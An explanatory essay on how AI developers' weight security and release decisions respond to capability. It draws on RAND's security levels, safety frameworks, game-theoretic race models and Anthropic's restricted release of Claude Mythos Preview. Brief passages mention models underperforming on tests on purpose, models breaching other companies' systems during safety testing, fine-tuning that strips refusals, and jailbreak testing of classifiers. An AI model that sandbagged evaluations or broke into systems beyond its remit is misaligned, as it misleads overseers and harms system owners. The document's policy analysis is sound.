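# How AI developers' security and release decisions change as models become more capable

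## The decisions developers and governments make about a model

An AI developer that has trained a new model must decide how closely to guard it, who may use it, and whether to let anyone download a copy. Governments influence these decisions through law, export rules and less formal pressure. The decisions matter more as models gain abilities with dangerous uses. For example, a model that can find flaws in a company's software for its engineers can also find them for an attacker. Greater capability therefore gives developers and governments a reason to be more careful, but it is less clear whether they do become more careful, and whether capability is the reason when they do, because competition, security incidents, revenue and state pressure affect the same choices. Most of the hard cases involve frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.

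### Model weights

Developers' security and release decisions mainly concern a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that the weights determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so define its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

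A model's weights cost a lot to train but little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights does not need the computing, data and research that went into them. The thief still needs the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, but RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

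A developer cannot recall a copy of a model once someone else has it. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can close an abusive account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. None of these measures affect a copy on someone else's machine, and the holder can pass on further copies indefinitely. The copy keeps any refusals trained into its weights, but Özcan and colleagues describe how users can remove these cheaply by fine-tuning (further training on new data), and how well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms offer little more protection. Meta's prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

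NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, points out that users of large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. This may make takedown requests more effective for large models than for small ones. A request might stop a service that runs on rented computers, but the model file would still exist.

Stealing a model has the same result as publishing it, but without the developer's consent. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

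### Guarding, hosting and publishing

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft by outsiders, insiders or states. Hosted access means using a model on its provider's servers, through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). A developer that offers hosted access chooses its customers and its safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring). If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

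A developer can be strict about one of these and lax about another. It can guard the weights closely and still sell hosted access to anyone who pays. It can also vary the safeguards by customer, as Google did in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, trusted cyber defenders get the model first and without cyber guardrails, while developers, enterprises and consumers wait. For the defenders, Google relies on its choice of users instead of those guardrails.

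The decisions also constrain each other. RAND notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding particular copies has no further value. Hosted access also exposes a model to some extent, because an outsider can train a second model to imitate it. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among 38 routes an attacker might take.

Access to a model can range from fully closed to fully open. In the most closed arrangement, only the developer's own staff use the model. Next is restricted release, which gives access to approved users, and then general hosted access, which sometimes lets customers fine-tune the model on the provider's servers. In a more open arrangement, a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, so the developer shares the weights without making them public. An open-weight release makes the weights public, with or without licence conditions.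 In the most open arrangement, the developer also publishes the training data and code, and outsiders can try to rebuild the model from scratch. Özcan and colleagues avoid the term "open-source" for most so-called open models because their developers withhold the data or the full code.

Releasing a model more openly has benefits. NTIA observes, for example, that a hospital or bank can run a downloaded model without sending its data to the developer. This privacy also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. Unlike most release decisions, publishing a model for download cannot be reversed, which is why it is so heavily debated.

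### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the kind of operation it should defeat, because "secure" means little unless the attacker is specified. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scale to research know-how, which is harder to contain because it exists in people's memories as well as on servers.

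| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
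| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

Some steps between security levels require much more of a company than others. SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere, and it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND regarded as among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 does cover them, so the company has to cut the number of people who can access the weights and require the rest to work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the company stops relying on software assurances at critical points and builds the protection into hardware, which reduces productivity and convenience much more.

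RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a proposed standard for data centres. There is much less agreement about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs.

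### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out which capabilities call for which protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compares twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protection or a different release decision. Governments have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

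To set the cyber threshold in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind starts by naming the danger, which is a model that helps someone develop, prepare or carry out a cyberattack, and identifying the main foreseeable ways such a model could lead to severe harm.

It then sets the threshold at the minimum a model must be able to do to make such a route possible. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it gives attackers enough help, usually called "uplift", with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. How much help is enough remains a matter of judgement. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, collects the cyber thresholds of six large developers. The Forum found most of them converging on two abilities: helping non-experts mount sophisticated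 attacks and carrying out whole attacks without a human. It found no agreed meaning for words such as "significant".

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first external release of a new frontier model. It gives the model extra tools and computing power so that the results approach what a determined user could get out of it. It also sets an alert threshold below the danger level to flag a model that may reach that level before the next full assessment.

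Developers use several kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must solve a set security task, such as breaking into a prepared machine. A cyber range is a simulated network, and a controlled trial compares people working with and without AI. The Frontier Model Forum warns that solutions to some exercises may have been in the training data, that cyber ranges may have no defenders, and that a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers in its own section.

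If the model has reached the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends protecting its weights at "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. For hosted access, it requires safeguards, a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and approval from an internal body before release. The company concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it does not recommend SL3. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, and that higher security would slow innovation. It recommends SL4 for a model able to replace any of Google's own AI research teams at similar cost.

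When a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind must decide how much security to apply and defend that decision. It may accept a lower level of security if that level matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

A developer's decisions about a model depend heavily on what it compares the model with. A capability threshold can be absolute, defined only by what the model can do, or relative, defined by comparison with existing models. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is absolute because it measures added harm against a world without generative AI, a baseline that doesn't change as rival models improve. Amazon's threshold, as Frontier Model Forum records it, requires uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that rises whenever someone publishes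 a strong model. When METR compared the policies, Meta's framework had a similar test, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

Suppose one developer builds the first model that can break into well-defended networks, and a second developer matches it six months later. Under an absolute threshold, both models need strong protection. Under a relative threshold, the first model needs strong protection, but if its weights are public by the time the second is built, the second model and any others that are no more capable than the first may need none.

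The underlying idea is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is appealing because withholding something attackers already have inconveniences honest users and protects nobody. But small additions accumulate. Ten releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can all pass a marginal test and together raise the risk far beyond what anyone would have accepted from a single release. The comparison also has to be with models people can obtain and use freely. A rival's closely monitored hosted model is a poor baseline for a model that criminals can download and run on their own computers.

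A framework can combine absolute and marginal risk. Google DeepMind's threshold is absolute, but the company considers marginal risk when it chooses its response. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, it expects its own release to add little risk. A rival's release can therefore change what a developer's own policy requires. A developer that relaxes its protections after such a release may be following its framework exactly, and one that publishes a powerful model may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the danger already existed.

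### What counts as evidence of a changed attitude

Outsiders have to infer how worried a developer is from what its executives say, what it commits to in writing, what it spends on protection, and which releases it delays or abandons. Those that require a larger sacrifice are generally better evidence, because a developer that had not changed its mind would be unlikely to make one.

Delaying a release can be much stronger evidence that a developer is worried about a model than issuing a public warning, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 90 per cent of worried developers would issue a public warning about a powerful new model, and 80 per cent of unworried ones would too, since a warning also advertises the model. An observer who starts at even odds should end up only about 53 per cent confident that a developer who issues the warning is worried. Now suppose 30 per cent of worried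 developers would hold a finished model back for three months, compared with 3 per cent of unworried ones. A delay should raise the observer's confidence from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. The absence of a delay is weaker evidence, lowering it only to about 42 per cent, because most worried developers in the example do not delay either.

Written commitments give critics something to check, but a developer can rewrite them. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The last raised the security standard for misuse risks to SL2+, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as one of that version's two main changes. A later version could lower it again. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that the developer will use it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight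 models of the time without any public assessment against its own framework. A law such as California's makes commitments more expensive to break and therefore more credible, but the existence of a framework then reveals less about the developer's own views.

ASacrifice by a developer does not by itself show that it considers a model dangerous, since it may have another reason to make it. Companies would guard their weights as trade secrets even if the models were harmless, so spending on SL1 or SL2 shows little beyond competence. Spending on SL4 is stronger evidence, because the developer accepts slower research in order to stop foreign intelligence services, although a company with valuable secrets might want that too. A developer may delay a release because the product is unfinished or because it is short of computers. A developer that withholds weights gives up goodwill and outside improvements,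 but it also keeps something to sell.

A developer's decision to protect a model more plausibly reflects concern about its capabilities, rather than another motive, when the developer named the triggering ability in advance, acted soon after a test found it, and kept the protection in place while a competitor shipped without it. Similarly, a government shows more concern by enforcing a rule against its own country's leading developers than through a minister's speech about dangerous models, because enforcement can reduce the country's exports and its lead over rivals, while a speech puts almost nothing at risk.

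## Why greater capability changes the incentives, and why it may not change them enough

As a model becomes more capable, its developer has more reason to spend money on protecting the weights. But the developer pays for all of the protection, while much of the damage from a theft falls on others, such as the companies whose networks the thieves then attack. The developer can therefore spend more than before and still spend much less than the danger justifies.

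### A model of security spending

Let s be what a developer spends on weight security, in millions of dollars, and let the probability of theft fall as s rises:

p(s) = p₀·exp(−ks)

Here p₀ is the probability of theft with no spending, and k measures how effective the spending is. A theft causes a total loss L, and the developer bears a share a of it. The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss, which is s + a·L·p₀·exp(−ks). It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, at the point where k·p₀·a·L·exp(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives

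s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·a·L)

or zero if the logarithm is negative, because then even the first dollar costs more than it saves. Society bears the whole loss, so its preferred spending follows from the same formula with a = 1.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose p₀ = 0.2, k = 0.02 per $1 million (so each extra million removes about 2 per cent of the remaining risk), and the developer bears a tenth of the loss.

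| Total loss from a theft | Developer spends | Society would want | Chance of theft at the developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | nothing | $69 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $69 million | $184 million | 5% |
| $100 billion | $184 million | $300 million | 0.5% |

If the loss is $1 billion, the first million dollars of security would save the developer only about $400,000, so it spends nothing. It starts spending once the loss passes $2.5 billion, although spending would benefit society once the loss passes $250 million.

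Beyond that point, spending rises only with the logarithm of the loss, so each tenfold increase in L adds the same $115 million. The gap between private and social spending stays at (1/k)·ln(1/a), which is also about $115 million here because the developer bears a tenth of the loss.

Society's preferred spending grows as slowly as the developer's, so slow growth is not a failure in itself. The problem is that the developer's spending leaves more risk. Whether a theft would cost $10 billion or $100 billion, the expected loss to everyone is $500 million at the developer's level of spending, compared with $50 million at society's preferred level.

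The model is related to one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for ordinary computer security. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, they found that, for two broad classes of breach function, a company should spend at most about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. The developer in the example stays within that limit, since it spends $69 million, or about 35 per cent of the $200 million it expects to lose without any security. But the limit is based only on the company's own expected loss, so a company can stay within it and still ignore the nine-tenths of the damage that falls on others.

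Maryland Smith Research (2026) describes the Gordon-Loeb model as static but adaptable, because a company can update its inputs as threats change. For AI developers, those inputs may well worsen as models improve, since more valuable models attract better attackers and each dollar spent on security then stops fewer of them. If this halves k to 0.01 while the loss stays at $10 billion, the developer still spends $69 million, but the chance of theft doubles to 10 per cent and the best amount for society would now be about $300 million.

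### What the model leaves out

Security takes time as well as money. RAND expected its higher security levels to reduce productivity, and a developer in a race may lose customers or its lead while it puts them in place. In the $10 billion case, if each dollar spent on security also causes a dollar of losses from delay, the developer's security spending falls from $69 million to $35 million. If it causes three dollars of losses, the developer spends nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that startups can lose their investors' backing if they fail to grow as promised, so a short delay can be expensive.

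Customers give developers a reason to spend more on security if they pay more for a well-protected product. If higher sales return half of every dollar spent on security, the developer in the same example spends $104 million. However, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that companies underinvest when consumers cannot judge how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Both conditions apply to weight theft. A bank that buys hosted access cannot easily inspect the provider's defences, and it may care much more about its own data than about what a thief does with the model.

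Reputation and liability raise *a*, the developer's share of the loss. If the loss is large enough that the developer is already spending, doubling that share from 10 to 20 per cent adds about $35 million of spending, however large the loss is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that damage to trust and reputation might create stronger incentives than short-term competition does, but acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in AI.

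Legal liability is also uncertain. In the report's next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so a small developer can bear only a small share of a very large loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, on the theory that insurers would require minimum precautions.

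Publishing the weights may also bring revenue, wider adoption or outside improvements. In the model, publication is like a certain theft. If the loss is $1 billion, a developer expects to lose $20 million if it keeps the weights closed and loses $100 million if it publishes them, so it publishes if the benefits are worth more than $80 million to it. If the loss is $10 billion, the benefits must be worth more than about $880 million.

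The benefit needed to justify publication therefore rises roughly in proportion to the danger, while security spending rises only with the logarithm of the danger. If this is right, greater capability should affect release decisions more strongly than security budgets. The comparison assumes that publication and theft do equal harm, and that no equally dangerous model is already public. If one were, L would be close to zero.

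### Developers in a race

The spending model considers a developer acting alone, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

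Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. It also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

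With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, for example, two teams take every precaution, but five teams run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the five teams' risk to 20 per cent.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. With two teams and the same parameter values, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when every team knows all capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

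In this model, "capability" means a team's skill at building AI, not the power of the AI itself, and µ measures how much that skill matters compared with taking fewer safety precautions. The value of success and the harm from a disaster are fixed, so the model can't be used to predict what developers will do as AI becomes more dangerous.

Weight security also fits the model only partly. Strong security slows research, as other precautions do, but it also helps prevent a theft that could give a rival the lead. A racing developer may therefore protect its weights well even while rushing its testing.

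*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition makes developers reluctant to delay. In an illustrative case with three developers, another month of delay would be justified under a common rule if it reduced the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points. A developer in a race would accept the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5. Gan chose the strength of that contest to make the developers put half their computing power into research, so the 7.5 points depend on that assumption and do not measure real companies' motives.

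In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. If every developer published its research findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under that rule. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. The result applies only to publishing research findings, and a developer can release a model's weights without publishing its findings.

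### When danger favours restraint

Firms may choose not to race if the danger to themselves is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader holds back so that safety can catch up. If it is intermediate, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

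Both firms do better by keeping to the safe pace than by racing when the hazard from racing is at least as large as the profit growth they give up. For example, if profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race and 10 per cent at the safe pace, the safe pace is better for both when racing carries an effective hazard of at least 10 per cent a year. But each firm may still fear that the other will race, so the middle range has two possible outcomes.

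*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a simpler game, where two developers must commit to being always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk to an unsafe developer is below about 52 per cent, both choose to be unsafe. When it is above about 92 per cent, both choose to be safe, and in between they may settle on either outcome. The exact percentages depend on the game's payoffs, but the risk needed for both to choose safety is very high.

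These results are more hopeful than the spending model mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose everything in a disaster, whereas the developer in the spending example bears a tenth of the damage. A loss of control that destroyed the industry would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a theft that led to attacks on hospitals would be closer to the spending example. Developers might therefore respond much more strongly to some dangerous capabilities than to others.

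Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information about rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch their rivals closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency is more relevant to them.

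### Safety in an ordinary market

Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. In its setup, one provider invests in safety and then bargains over fees with several competing firms, which add their own safety training before competing for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model.

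Tsoy finds that the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its investment creates.

Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees. Adding new liability raises safety investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it can lower investment by reducing everyone's profits. Total safety investment is generally lower when firms use an open-weight model instead, because no provider is investing on behalf of them all.

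These incentives depend on accidents costing the provider's customers money. They are weaker for harm done with stolen weights, because most of the victims may have no dealings with the provider.

Tsoy's model can also be used to check the spending model, because it uses a different curve, on which accidents fall more slowly as investment grows. If theft followed one version of this curve, the spending target would rise with the square root of the loss, so a tenfold increase in the loss would raise the target about threefold. A developer bearing a tenth of the loss would then aim for about 32 per cent of society's target however large the loss became, and the gap in dollars would keep growing. The spending model gives a more favourable result, in which the gap stays at $115 million.

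### What states want

A government bears more of the harm from a stolen or misused model than the developer does. If a $10 billion loss fell mainly on one country and its government counted 80 per cent of it, the spending formula would give $173 million, close to the $184 million it gives for society as a whole. But governments also want capable models for intelligence, defence and economic growth, and they compare their own models with those of rival states.

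*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state that values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Such a state loses ground if it pauses for safety unless the rival pauses too, so both keep racing and spend as little as possible on safety. This formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would cause, so the pessimistic result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are less worried, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of concern, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while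 the weaker state tries to overtake it.

Greater capability could make states more cautious or more willing to race, because it increases both the harm from losing control and the benefit of winning. In the model, governments respond to the harm they perceive, so a frightening demonstration could change policy before any harm occurs.

A state's motives also affect the three decisions about a model differently. A government that wants to stay ahead has good reason to protect the weights from foreign spies, but the same ambition makes it reluctant to slow development or limit its own agencies' access. Publishing a model may spread the country's technology abroad, but it also gives that technology to rivals.

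American policy in 2026 showed these mixed motives. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a White House committed to deregulation was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after some became able to find software flaws extraordinarily quickly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion of government testing a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation to beat China.

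The accord that President Trump and six large AI and chip companies signed in September was much weaker than gatekeeping. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

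### Rival explanations

Competition, incidents, revenue and state pressure can each lead developers to make the same changes in protection or release as greater capability does, but the timing and details of those changes should differ depending on the cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Protection tightens soon after tests find a new dangerous ability | Weaker models get the same protection, or equally capable ones get none |
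| Competition | Developers hold back while they lead and relax when rivals catch up | A developer keeps a costly restriction after rivals ship without one |
| Incidents | The change follows a leak, breach or misuse and addresses that failure | The change comes before any incident |
| Revenue | Developers publish weights when adoption is worth more than sales of access | A developer turns away paying customers with no prospect of later gain |
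| State pressure | The change follows an order, a contract or a threat | Developers outside that government's reach make the same change |

The explanations overlap, because greater capability can cause incidents, attract customers and alarm governments. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A weaker model could not have caused such an incident. The same week, according to *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), officials met the leading companies to discuss government review of models before launch, after several incidents in which models seemingly went rogue. A company that then tightened its controls could have been responding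 to its models' capability, the incidents, government pressure or all three.

Comparing decisions can sometimes show whether a developer restricts a model because of its capability or to protect revenue. If two developers have equally capable models and only the one that sells hosted access withholds its weights, revenue is the better explanation. Capability is the better explanation if a developer restricts a model months before any incident or government demand, and relaxes the restriction only when its safeguards improve. A developer that relaxes a restriction on the day a rival releases an equivalent model is harder to classify, because it could be responding to competition or applying a capability threshold set relative to other available models.

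## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early example of a developer withholding a model over concerns about misuse. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

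By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it had some evidence that misuse was possible. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model for propaganda. But the next-largest version, already public, scored 6.72, and two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so withholding the original was no longer achieving much. The lack of misuse is also little evidence of whether the delay helped, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

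Anthropic, a US developer, restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after its staff had seen the model break into widely used software. OpenAI, by contrast, was mostly guessing about what people might do with GPT-2.

### The hacking ability Anthropic reported

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then build an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them on its own.

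*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded, on a five-step scale, the worst crash each could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, taking control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

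The researchers' method required little skill. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. In those runs, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Most large developers' cyber thresholds cover the same two abilities, helping non-experts and carrying out attacks without human guidance.

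Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for hacking. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any rival developer that builds a good enough programming model will also have built one that is good at hacking, even if it did not intend to.

### The decision and the terms of access

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the primary reasons for that decision.

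Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. The company gave up general sales that its own rules allowed, which is some evidence that its concern was real. But it had not said in advance which capability would trigger a restriction, and it could lift the restriction whenever it chose.

Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25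 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

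### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but in some areas Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told.

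Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so they sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. More than 95 per cent of sessions still involved no switch. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

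A US export-control directive soon interrupted access to both models, but Anthropic kept the split when it restored access. On 21 August it gave business customers some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's own code, returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and gives the customer no way to ask for an exploit.

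Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same division on 1 September, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Version 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can use the Mythos version for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's price.

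### How large the jump was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit-building. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

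Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also funded a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview did poorly on curl, a heavily audited programming library that other AI tools had already scanned. It reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview had clearer advantages in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

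If older public models can already find most flaws, early access to Mythos Preview helps defenders less than the programme's publicity suggests. Keeping the model from attackers may still help a great deal, because attackers also need exploits, and the model was clearly ahead at building them.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for giving defenders early access depends on five claims:

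1. Models like Mythos Preview make serious attacks much cheaper and easier.
2. Other developers will soon have similar models, and some may release them without adequate safeguards.
3. Anthropic can limit access to people who will use the model for defence.
4. Defenders can use the time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
5. The added security is worth more than what everyone else loses by waiting.

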